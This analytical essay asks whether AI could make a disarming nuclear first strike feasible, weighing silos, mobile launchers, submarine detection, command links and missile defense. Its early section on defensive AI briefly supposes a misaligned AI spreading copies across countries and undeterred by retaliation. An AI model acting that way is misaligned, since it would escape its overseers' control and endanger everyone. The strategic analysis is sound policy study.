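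### Whether defensive AI of equal strength is enough

One hopeful argument is that well-behaved AI could hold off hostile AI of the same strength. Otto and SammyDMartin examine this claim for AI that reliably does what its operators want and find several asymmetries.

A defender against a hostile AI has to obey the law. A private security company can act freely only on its clients' systems, and police can usually act only after a crime and within their own country. The AI can steal money and computing power, but the defender can openly hire people, spend money and call on the authorities. The legal handicap matters less between states, since armies and intelligence services can act abroad. But their operations may look like preparations for war, which brings back the security dilemma.

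Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, points out that the need for human approval can slow defenders even if the law is no obstacle. An attack gives AI a clear signal of success, such as a program that runs or a connection that opens. Defense often gives no such signal, and a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each risky action. If the attacker's AI acts once a minute and each defensive action waits 30 minutes for approval, the attacker takes 30 actions for every one by the defender. More reliable AI would narrow this gap, and defenders can already automate actions that are easy to reverse.

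Some countries also cannot count on having AI as strong as their rivals'. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that other countries' cyber defenses now depend on access that a foreign government can withdraw in days.

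The most general objection is what Otto and SammyDMartin call the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in one field, and that victory is enough to take over, the defender loses even after succeeding in every other field. This is true almost by definition, but it explains why adding layers of defense can help less than expected. Suppose an attacker could win through any of four fields, and each field has three independent layers of defense that each fail 20 percent of the time. All three layers in a field fail together 0.8 percent of the time, so the defender holds all four fields about 97 percent of the time. If one field has only a single layer, that figure drops to 78 percent.

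The theorem is less alarming for a nuclear power, which can lose in several fields and still deter attacks. But deterrence works only against an attacker that fears retaliation, and a misaligned AI with copies in many countries might not.

### Extending the evidence to superintelligence

A model's successes are better evidence about future systems than its failures are. A superintelligence could almost certainly break into any network that a 2026 model can, but where a 2026 model fails, a newer one may succeed within months. For example, no public model had completed The Last Ones before April, and by December two models had solved a much harder network the first time AISI used it.

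Success at one task does not automatically carry over to another. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If each of the next five models cut the cost by the same proportion, a success would cost about $1.50. Attacks on similar office networks would then be almost free, but that would not show that AI could enter a military system with no outside connection.

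| Limit on attackers in 2026 | Could superintelligence remove it? | What might still stop a disarming attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI cyberattacks are noisy and use familiar weaknesses | Probably, by finding new flaws and hiding better | Isolated systems, verified software and ways to give orders without the network |
| AI has not clearly helped novices in the laboratory | Probably, through better instruction and automation | The time a disease takes to spread, and crews already at sea |
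| Drones depend on pilots and radio links | Largely, through onboard control | Production time, range, and weapons that are hidden or deep underground |

Defenders with superintelligence could also verify far more software, detect outbreaks sooner and build better interceptors. The 2026 evidence is not enough to determine whether attackers or defenders would improve faster.

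## Whether nuclear forces would survive a first strike

For a nuclear power, the most important contest between attack and defense is over its own nuclear weapons. States protect these weapons by hardening (putting missiles in reinforced silos), concealment (hiding and moving them) and redundancy (owning many weapons of several kinds). To escape retaliation, an attacker has to find nearly all of them and destroy them within minutes of one another.

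Nuclear forces are harder to destroy when their owner fears an attack. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their truck-mounted missiles in garrisons in peacetime and disperse them in a crisis, and that most navies have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. An attacker who struck by surprise in peacetime would therefore face mostly fixed targets in known locations, plus a few submarines at sea, but would face many more moving targets during a crisis.

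### Silos and accuracy

Rivals know where each other's silos are, so a silo protects its missile only by withstanding explosions. The political scientists Lieber and Press accept that neither superpower could have disarmed the other in the later decades of the Cold War, but they argued in a 2017 article that greater accuracy has since removed much of the protection silos gave. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of that article, puts an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent in 2017. If two warheads were fired at each of 300 silos, about 248 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about 3 at the 2017 rate.

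In 1985 an attacker could not make up for poor accuracy by firing more warheads. The first explosion could destroy or deflect the next warhead to arrive, a problem called fratricide, so a miss also spoiled the follow-up shot. Ludvik (2017), reviewing the article in *Article Review 88*, explains why accuracy removes the problem. If the first modern warhead arrives, it will destroy the silo, so it doesn't matter if the explosion spoils the second shot. If the first breaks down on the way, there is no explosion at the target to stop the second. The 99 percent figure is still right only if the two warheads fail for unrelated reasons. If both had the same design fault, the true figure would be closer to 90 percent.

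A more accurate attack would also kill fewer civilians, because warheads that land closer to their targets can be much smaller. A 1986 study that Pimpale cites estimated that half-megaton ground bursts on American silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people at once and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout. If half of an attacker's warheads land within 50 meters of the target, 5 kilotons is enough to destroy a silo. If half land within 10 to 15 meters, 0.3 kilotons is enough. Pimpale estimates that an attack with the smallest warheads would kill tens of thousands of people. Some short- and medium-range missiles had 50-meter accuracy by 2017, but no intercontinental missile did. Smaller warheads would not make retaliation less likely, though they might make a leader less reluctant to strike.

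None of this requires AI. Silos still force an attacker to use many warheads, however. Attacking each of America's 400 silos with two warheads would take 800. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that China had more than 600 deliverable warheads, which would have been too few. He expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would be enough but would leave only about 200 for every other target. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* defends silos on these grounds, but it assumes that destroying one takes several high-yield warheads. Lieber and Press's figures suggest that two accurate ones would be enough.

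Empty silos further increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. China has built 320 silos in its western fields. If only 100 held missiles and an attacker could not tell which, it would have to use 640 warheads, two per silo, to destroy those 100 missiles. A state can also try to launch its silo missiles before the attack lands, if its warning systems give it time.

### Mobile launchers and radar satellites

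A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries and fires one long-range missile. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. A nuclear explosion some distance away can wreck one, so its safety depends on the attacker not knowing where it is.

Satellite cameras can't keep track of launchers by themselves because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that these conditions hold about 30 percent of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, and some radar satellites can pick out moving vehicles.

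The main obstacle to tracking launchers by satellite has been cost. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a group of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given place only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites at roughly $1 billion each. MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

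Companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, at least 99 percent less than the price of a satellite in the 2007 study. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each one scans only about a hundredth of the area. A hundred small satellites cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion, so the price of scanning a given area has fallen far less than the price of a satellite. A tenfold saving from AI would matter, because the scanning power of those 88 large satellites would then cost about $4 billion to $9 billion, before launch costs. Pimpale thinks that continuous radar coverage is possible even without AI, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028.

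A launcher that has been found can still escape by driving on while the attacking missile is in flight. Let v be the launcher's speed, t the time between the last sighting and the explosion, and r the distance within which a warhead destroys a launcher. If the attacker doesn't know which way the launcher went, it needs roughly vt/r warheads to cover a single road and (vt/r)² to cover open country. The table assumes that v is 30 kilometers an hour and r is 2.5 kilometers.

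| Minutes since the last sighting | Warheads to cover one road | Warheads to cover open country |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 30 | 6 | 36 |
| 60 | 12 | 144 |

Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that destroying a mobile launcher would take up to a dozen warheads if it is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use many roads or drive off them. At 36 warheads per launcher, destroying 100 launchers would take 3,600. New START, the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026.

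The squared term also explains why simple defenses work. If mobile launchers drive twice as fast in open country, an attacker needs four times as many warheads. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that faster driving was one example of a low-tech response. An attacker wouldn't need a barrage if it could send its missiles updated target positions in flight, but American missiles can't receive them because planners fear that an enemy would interfere with the signal. The United States would therefore need new missiles as well as tracking satellites.

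Disguise makes the search harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked like an ordinary freight truck. Suppose a country hides 100 such launchers among 200,000 trucks, and the attacker's image-recognition software correctly identifies 99 percent of the launchers and 99 percent of the ordinary trucks. It will flag 99 launchers and about 2,000 ordinary trucks, so only about one in 21 flagged vehicles will be a launcher.

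The software may also be overconfident. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on a slanting view of a single missile, then tested it on a near-vertical view of several. It was right 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. The test took place in 2021 or earlier, and newer software is surely much better at recognizing vehicles, but an attacker cannot train it on tricks that the defender is saving for wartime.

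Pimpale agrees that the defenses are cheap. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, opaque fabric over the mesh blocks cameras, and decoy trucks multiply the targets. A government could put all three in place within months. He expects attackers to answer with satellite lasers that detect exhaust leaking from the resulting tunnels, and defenders to respond by sealing the tunnels or using electric trucks. By then the defender would have an expensive network of fixed shelters, much like those the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. Still, he accepts that many launchers would probably survive. MacDonald goes further, concluding that radar satellites are unlikely to undermine mobile missiles at all, because the countermeasures cost little or already exist.

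Small countries have less room to hide their launchers. Lieber and Press used maps of North Korea's roads to show how vulnerable its launchers are to modern sensors, but Ludvik points out that they say in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to Russia or China. Lieber also told Inside Science that even North Korea can be expected to find countermeasures to whatever the United States develops.

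### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all radio waves, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other.

Missile submarines have not always been safe. During the Cold War the United States placed underwater microphones across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which many Soviet submarines had to pass through, and sent its own submarines to follow them. In the mid-1980s the commander of the US Pacific Fleet was confident that he knew where the Soviet missile submarines were. Pimpale thinks the United States has since lost this ability against both Russia and China. Lieber and Press rely on the Cold War record because current data are secret. Ludvik observes that they therefore show how vulnerable submarines were and could become,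 but not how vulnerable they are now.

**Sonar.** Passive sonar listens for submarines, and its range depends on how well it can separate their sound from the noise of the ocean. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* describes how AI can help by comparing the noise a stretch of ocean should produce with the noise microphones record. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine, but the pulse gives away the searcher's position. Pimpale puts active sonar's range at roughly 50 to 100 kilometers. At that range, if submarines could be anywhere in 26 million square kilometers of ocean, watching all of it at once would take about 800 to 3,300 search ships. Russia and China keep their submarines closer to home, in waters their navies can defend. Watching an area of 500,000 square kilometers would take only 16 to 64 ships,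 but the defending navy could attack them.

A moving submarine's wake also disturbs the surface. Pimpale calls wake detection highly promising, because most of the progress would come from better signal processing. Fetter and Sankaran are much more doubtful. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimeters, which satellite radar might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. When the radar scans a wide area, its images are about ten times coarser. A submarine at a depth of 100 meters, moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometers an hour), produces no detectable surface waves. Missile submarines on patrol rarely need to hurry, so they lose little by slowing down. Fetter and Sankaran rely here on a 1987 book by the naval analyst Tom Stefanick. A better radar might change what counts as detectable, but it would still have to distinguish an extremely faint pattern from ordinary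 waves.

Lidar measures reflected laser light, so it can detect a submarine that is standing still. Pimpale reports that it works down to about 200 meters and that China is trying to reach 500. Even very clear seawater absorbs or scatters about 2 percent of the light per meter, so an echo from 500 meters would be more than 100,000 times fainter than one from 200. But depth may not protect a submarine much, because 200 meters already covers much of its normal operating range. Cloud and sea ice protect it better. If each of four submarines has an independent 30 percent chance of being under clear sky, all four are exposed about one day in 120. Pimpale points out that an attacker planning a surprise can choose its day, but a government that fears an imminent attack can't wait four months for clear skies.

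**Magnetic sensors.** A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor 1,000 times as sensitive therefore reaches only 10 times as far. Ordinary sensors work at a few hundred meters, and Pimpale cites a Chinese design from 2017 with a range of 6 kilometers. Sensors with these ranges are more useful for confirming a submarine's position than for searching an ocean.

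**Undersea drones.** Drones could carry any of the sensors that work underwater. AI would help them most by letting them operate alone, which they do poorly now. Power and communication are harder problems, since batteries run down, diesel engines are noisy, and a drone that reports its position may reveal itself. If each drone could detect a submarine within 5 kilometers, covering 26 million square kilometers would take about 330,000 drones. The few thousand in *AI 2027* would fall far short of that, but might be enough to wait outside ports and follow each submarine as it left. The submarine could then lead its followers past its own side's warships and sensors, a tactic the Soviets called delousing. Its government would also see the drones as a threat to its deterrent, and would probably send more submarines to sea.

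### Whether AI could make the search affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that high costs, rather than the laws of physics, have prevented disarming strikes. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper for the leading country to develop and build, while its rival still pays the old price. This could shift the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons, in the attacker's favor. A $1 million decoy is worth building if the attacker must spend $5 million to see through it, but not if AI cuts that cost to $500,000.

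Pimpale's own figures suggest a saving smaller than tenfold. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, direct costs, including production and launches, make up 31 to 51 percent of spending. The rest goes to research, development and administration. If AI made all of that free and left direct costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting direct costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths.

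Pimpale's partial answer is that engineering and testing also make up much of the price of components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but AI would have to transform suppliers and factories as well as design offices. Pimpale calls mass production the biggest uncertainty, because experienced workers hold much of the necessary knowledge and nobody has written it down.

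His assumptions about AI look cautious by comparison. He expected AI systems to complete multi-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software advances may therefore come years before the factories can use them.

### Speed of progress or physics

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and to 80,000 Hours in 2026 that decoys, other countermeasures and the size of the search will probably preserve deterrence. They cite a recent paper by Stefanick, who judges that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

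The two sides reach different conclusions but agree on some points. Pimpale accepts that no single sensor can find all the submarines and that cheap measures can protect launchers. Winter-Levy accepts that temporary windows of vulnerability may open, and Lalwani says that a fast takeoff, in which AI progress becomes extremely rapid, could change the answer.

Their main disagreement about launchers is over timing. A defender can cover its roads within months, while satellites take at least a year or two to build and are hard to hide. The attacker gains an advantage only if the defender fails to notice the satellites or responds slowly. Pimpale therefore stresses secrecy and suggests a country might covertly add radar to communications satellites such as Starlink.

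For submarines, timing favors the attacker. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could build a surveillance system in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven, even if AI did almost all the design work. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, though they do not predict that it will. The field would make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had its first deployment.

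A century of progress would help some sensors much more than others. If sensitivity normally doubles every five years, a century would multiply it by about a million. A magnetic sensor could then in principle reach 100 times as far, but waves, rocks and solar activity also disturb the magnetic field and would keep the actual range shorter. Lidar would reach only about 350 meters deeper in very clear water, and it would still need a clear sky. A microphone that already picks up the ocean's background noise would gain almost nothing from greater sensitivity. It would need better software to separate the submarine from the noise.

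The thought experiment also speeds up only the attacker. An old submarine can carry new decoys and change its patrol routes, so the defender can sometimes adapt without building a new one. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes Rand researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may help military deception more than detection.

| Obstacle to a disarming strike | Mainly physics or pace? | What could remove it |
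|---|---|---|
| Slow, deep submarines leave almost no surface wake | Physics | Radar that separates tiny disturbances from ordinary waves |
| Cloud and ice block lidar | Physics | A different sensor |
| Radar satellites are expensive | Pace | Cheap mass production |
| Mesh, decoys and disguise protect launchers | Pace | Secrecy, or a defender that reacts late |
| The attacker can't rehearse the real strike | Neither | Partial tests |

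The last obstacle, raised by Lalwani, is that a president might not believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was, even if the sensors worked. The US Navy could partly test the system by using it to find the Navy's own submarines or to predict when a Chinese one would return to port, but could not test it against deceptions that China was saving for war. In the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers had to modify the Patriot air-defense system's software eleven times before it worked against Iraqi missiles, which were breaking up in flight. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a nuclear attacker would not have time for such corrections.

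A superintelligence might also develop a new way to locate submarines. One candidate is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that no shielding can stop. Detectors must be huge because nearly all neutrinos pass through them too. Japan's Super-Kamiokande, for example, contains about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale describes a quantum effect that might allow far smaller detectors, but nobody knows whether the effect is physically possible.

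### Counting the survivors

In this example, a defender on alert has 300 silos and 100 mobile launchers, each with one warhead, and 4 submarines at sea, each with 64 warheads. The attacker fires two warheads at every silo, and each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. The attacker also has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher and each submarine. For each type of force, the average number of surviving warheads is the original number multiplied by the chance that a given silo, launcher or submarine survives.

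| Force | Warheads before the attack | Average left at 90% | Average left at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos, two shots each | 300 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Mobile launchers | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Submarines | 256 | 25.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 656 | about 39 | about 4 |
| Chance that nothing survives | | less than one in a million | 34% |

The average of 39 surviving warheads is misleading because the result depends mostly on how many of four submarines survive. In 66 percent of attacks none do, and the defender has about 13 warheads left, all on land. In another 29 percent one submarine survives, and the total is about 77. Whether these warheads would deter an attack depends on how much damage the attacker considers unacceptable, and on whether the surviving missiles could be launched and reach their targets.

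If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which makes the launchers its main problem. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 104 launchers and submarines, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent against each one. An AI that can find "almost all" of a rival's weapons is therefore not enough for a disarming strike.

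The result also depends on the alert level. In a surprise peacetime attack, the launchers would be in their garrisons, and two shots at each would leave only one launcher on average. The total at 90 percent would fall from 39 to about 30, nearly all of it on submarines. If the defender sent four more submarines to sea in a crisis, the total would rise to about 64.

Overconfidence matters far more. Suppose the attacker believes it can destroy 90 percent of the launchers and submarines, but the true figure is 25 percent, as with the Air Force program. It would expect about 39 warheads to survive, but about 270 would.

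### When one breakthrough exposes every submarine

These calculations assume independence, meaning that success against one submarine makes success against the next no more likely. That is doubtful, because an attacker would probably use the same sensors and software against all of them. Suppose the attacker relies on one new sensor that exposes all four submarines if it works and none if it doesn't. If the sensor has a 90 percent chance of working, the average number of surviving submarine warheads is still 25.6. But the chance that no submarine survives rises from 66 to 90 percent, and in the other 10 percent of cases all 256 warheads survive.

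A breakthrough against submarines does less harm to a country that also has other types of nuclear weapon. In the 99 percent case, a shared breakthrough against submarines raises the chance that nothing survives by only one percentage point, from 34 to 35 percent, because the attacker still has to destroy 100 launchers one by one. Britain lacks this protection because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

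A breakthrough that exposed launchers as well would be much more dangerous. If one system had a 99 percent chance of exposing every launcher and submarine, and otherwise exposed none, the average number of survivors would still be about 4, but the chance that nothing survives would rise from 34 to 96 percent. In Ellsberg's test, if nuclear devastation is a hundred times as bad as victory is good, an attacker would prefer to strike once it saw a 3 percent chance that its rival would strike first. This critical risk would otherwise be about 66 percent.

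The 99 percent is now the attacker's confidence in a single system that it has never used in war. If the attacker is only 90 percent confident, the critical risk rises to about 12 percent, and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of facing all 356 warheads on the launchers and submarines. The defender can observe new satellites and drones but not the attacker's confidence, so it may disperse its forces or build more weapons long before the attacker trusts its system.

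## Whether surviving missiles could be launched and get through

An attacker that misses a few submarines in its first strike has two more chances to escape retaliation. It can block or delay the launch order, or it can shoot down the missiles its victim fires back.

### From warning to launch order

Most public information about nuclear command concerns the United States. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the American system through an imagined Russian attack. Infrared satellites would probably detect the heat of the missiles' engines first, and ground radars would then confirm the attack. Missiles from another continent would give 15 to 30 minutes of warning. During that time, the President would join a series of scripted conference calls with military commanders, who would assess the warning and present the options.

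Only the President can order a nuclear strike. The President confirms his identity with codes on a card and chooses a prepared plan. The Pentagon's command center then sends a short encrypted order over several radio and satellite links at once. Crews check that the order is genuine, and at least two people must act before a weapon can be used.

The system has to make sure the weapons always work when the President orders their use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict because every extra check makes an unauthorized launch less likely but also takes time and gives an attacker one more thing to disrupt.

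### What an attack could break

The communication links to submarines are the weakest. Only very low radio frequencies reach submerged submarines, and navies transmit them from huge stations on land, which are easy targets. The American backup is a group of aircraft that trail long antennas. Pimpale notes that these aircraft transmit at about 200 kilowatts, a ninth of a land station's power, so an attacker could drown them out with its own transmitters. In peacetime they would probably be on the ground, where a surprise attack could destroy them.

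Launch orders can reach silos much more easily than mobile launchers, because a government can bury many cables cheaply and an attacker might find it simpler to destroy the silos than to cut the cables. Mobile launchers depend more on satellites, and the United States, for example, has only 11 military communications satellites in the highest orbits. General John Hyten, who used to run US Strategic Command, called the country's missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is adding many smaller satellites, which would be harder to destroy but have not passed the strict certification for nuclear use.

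A cyberattack could interfere with warnings or orders, because command systems use a lot of old software that almost certainly has flaws. But many of these systems are not connected to the internet, and an attacker that tests its methods on them risks being discovered. Pimpale thinks that an outright takeover is unlikely and that AI would be more useful for causing confusion and delay.

A strike on a country's leaders, called decapitation, would also mainly cause delay. All the major nuclear powers have some way to pass authority to others, but the successors must first confirm that the leaders are dead or cut off. Pimpale's rough guess is that this takes 5 to 15 minutes. Decapitation may also hurt the attacker by killing the only people who could surrender.

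A ten-minute delay in the launch order could leave missiles in silos to be destroyed before they launch, but it matters little to a submarine that can stay hidden for weeks. In the earlier example, an average of 39 warheads survive the first strike, about 26 of them on submarines. The victim can still use all 39 if the order reaches the submarines a day late, but only about 13 if it never arrives and the crews have no authority to launch without it.

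### Launch on warning and other backups

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This can make the retaliation much larger. If a fifth of the 300 silo missiles in the example were launched this way, the victim would have about 98 warheads instead of 39.

The United States keeps the option of launching on warning but has preferred not to depend on it. In a 1981 directive, President Reagan said the country would not rely on launching missiles irrevocably on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm actual detonations before launching. The Soviet Union also expected to absorb an attack before retaliating, partly because its radars would have confirmed the attack too late to respond sooner. Russia and China now seem to be moving toward launch on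 warning. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy permits nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that a massive air or missile attack has crossed its border, and a Chinese military text describes launching before enemy warheads arrive.

Another backup is to delegate launch authority in advance. Some American presidents have done so, but the details are secret. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. The available evidence suggests that it transfers launch authority to officers in a deep bunker if they cannot reach the leadership, and that those officers then decide whether to retaliate, contrary to popular accounts of a machine that would retaliate by itself. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but thought the risk of accidental war was too great.

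Each new British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if Britain has been destroyed and all contact is lost. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry similar orders. Such arrangements make decapitation less attractive, but they also give more people the means to start a nuclear war by mistake.

### Why less time to decide is doubly dangerous

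A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. One launched from a submarine near the coast can hit targets 3,000 kilometers inland in about 10 minutes. Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. They would therefore have time to respond to a missile launched from the United States, but not to one launched from a submarine near their coast.

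A government can make up those 5 minutes only by deciding faster, and the easiest step to drop is waiting for radar to confirm what satellites report. Suppose satellites falsely report a large attack once every ten years, and radar would wrongly confirm one in a hundred of those reports. A government that waits for both would face a false alarm about once in 1,000 years, instead of once every ten years if it acted on satellites alone. A faster attack therefore leaves the victim less able to retaliate if it still waits for radar, and makes accidental war more likely if it doesn't.

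False alarms have happened before. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American warning radars, and officials briefly suspected Soviet jamming. In 1979 or 1980, depending on the account, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute from waking President Carter to report hundreds of incoming missiles when he learned in a second call that the warning was a mistake.

Washington might also mistake an attack on its satellites during a conventional war for the start of a nuclear strike. The satellites that would carry American nuclear orders mostly carry ordinary military traffic, so an enemy might attack them to win a conventional battle.

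Submarines reduce both dangers, because a government that trusts them to survive does not have to decide within minutes whether to launch. If AI exposed submarines, the government would have to rely more on missiles that it must launch quickly, which would also put pressure on command.

### Interceptors that wait on the ground

Missile defense can target a long-range missile in any of three phases. In *The Golden Dome Proposal*, Lamb (2026) gives about three minutes for the boost phase, when the engines are burning; 20 to 30 minutes for the midcourse phase, when the warheads coast through space; and about 30 seconds for the terminal phase, when they fall through the atmosphere. Terminal defenses can protect only small areas, so defending a whole country depends mostly on the first two phases.

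America's national system has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, which try to collide with warheads in midcourse. They have hit the target in about 55 percent of intercept tests, but there have been only about 20 tests since 1999. If all 44 were available against the 39 surviving warheads and each had a 55 percent chance of a hit, about 16 warheads would get through. This assumes the interceptors could tell which objects were warheads.

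Stopping warheads in space is very hard. With no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can surround each warhead with cheap decoys. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined the easier case of a small number of North Korean missiles. It concluded that stopping even these remains a daunting challenge, and that many of the hard problems will probably stay unsolved for the next 15 years. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025), written by two leaders of that study, adds that the United States has spent almost $500 billion on missile defense over 70 years without showing that any system can stop even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

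### Interceptors that wait in orbit

An interceptor that reaches a missile while its engines are still burning doesn't have to deal with decoys, because the missile has not yet released any. But the launch site may be deep inside enemy territory, out of reach of interceptors based on land or at sea. In 1987 American scientists proposed Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to keep thousands of small interceptors in orbit. The Clinton administration canceled it in 1993. President Trump revived the idea in January 2025 with the program now called Golden Dome.

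Satellites in low orbits circle the Earth, so at any given moment nearly all of them are over the wrong place. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many a country would need. In simplified form, the number of orbiting interceptors for each missile fired is

A / π(vw)²

Here A is the area of the Earth's surface that the satellites pass over, v is the interceptor's speed, and w is the time it has to reach the missile, which is the missile's burn time minus the time the defense needs to detect the launch and respond. The table assumes an interceptor speed of 4 kilometers a second, a response time of 30 seconds, and satellites that cover latitudes up to 43 degrees, which makes A about 347 million square kilometers.

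| Missile's burn time | Interceptor's reach | In orbit to meet one missile | In orbit to meet ten fired together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 seconds (Russian SS-18) | 860 km | 150 | 1,500 |
| 190 seconds (probable for Chinese silo missiles) | 640 km | 270 | 2,700 |
| 100 seconds (feasible) | 280 km | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 60 seconds (proposed in the 1980s) | 120 km | 7,700 | 77,000 |

These figures are based on one interceptor per missile and no misses, so a realistic defense would need more interceptors. The burn time matters most, and the missile's owner controls it. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only 5 percent heavier than a slower-burning one. According to one report from the 1980s, a 60-second burn would reduce the payload by less than 20 percent.

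Responding in 15 seconds instead of 30 would help, but it would leave almost no time for human judgment, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch. Lighter interceptors do not solve the problem either. Wright (2026) found in *Space-based Missile Defense* that a proposed fleet of 2,000 would leave most of the sky uncovered. Filling the gaps would take about 14,000, and in most places even that many could stop only one missile at a time from the same site.

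### Golden Dome in late 2026

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than 60 percent would go to 7,800 orbiting interceptors. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that these could engage only ten targets at once, a ratio of 780 interceptors to each target.

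The Pentagon's own plan is smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September that the first stage, due in 2028, would use existing weapons against small attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on American leaders. More advanced technology, such as lasers, would follow by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed early ground tests for orbiting interceptors, and flight tests start in 2027.

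Even that plan may not be carried out. Guetlein told Congress in April that he would not produce orbiting interceptors unless they were affordable and scalable, Aviation Week reported. In August he warned that the whole effort would probably end without more money, and in September the Senate majority leader indicated that the extra money was unlikely to come.

Golden Dome's two goals affect stability differently. Protecting leaders from a surprise strike gives them more time to check a warning, which makes a mistaken launch less likely. Protecting cities from retaliation could make an American first strike safer for the United States. A rival cannot easily tell which purpose an interceptor serves, so it may react the same way to both.

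### The cost-exchange ratio and how AI might reverse it

Cold War critics of missile defense argued that because interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop, a rival could always afford to add missiles faster than the other side added interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, for example, the cost-exchange ratio is 10:1 against the defense.

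Pimpale argues that the savings he expects from AI could reverse this. If an interceptor cost the leader $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the cost ratio would be 10:1 in favor of defense. He also points out that the leader would have to stop only the missiles left after a first strike.

Pimpale expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, and thinks each could carry tens of small "kill vehicles", the parts that collide with warheads. With 300 interceptors carrying ten each, the attacker would have 3,000 kill vehicles against 39 warheads. If every warhead traveled with 10 convincing decoys, the attacker would still have about seven kill vehicles for each object. With 100 decoys per warhead, it would face 3,939 objects, more than it could engage. Pimpale suggests using lasers to tell warheads from decoys, since a pulse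 that vaporizes a little of an object's surface would push a lightweight decoy off course but hardly move a warhead.

For orbit, he makes the more ambitious estimate that 100,000 interceptors of about one ton each would cost around $20 billion, or $200,000 apiece including launch. Stein and colleagues use $1.3 million for the interceptor alone and call that an extreme low estimate. At that price and the current commercial launch price of about $4,200 per kilogram, the same fleet would cost about $550 billion. Roughly a fifth of the fleet would also need replacing every year, which would cost $4 billion a year at Pimpale's prices or $110 billion at the higher ones. Much of his saving comes from cheaper reusable rockets rather than AI.

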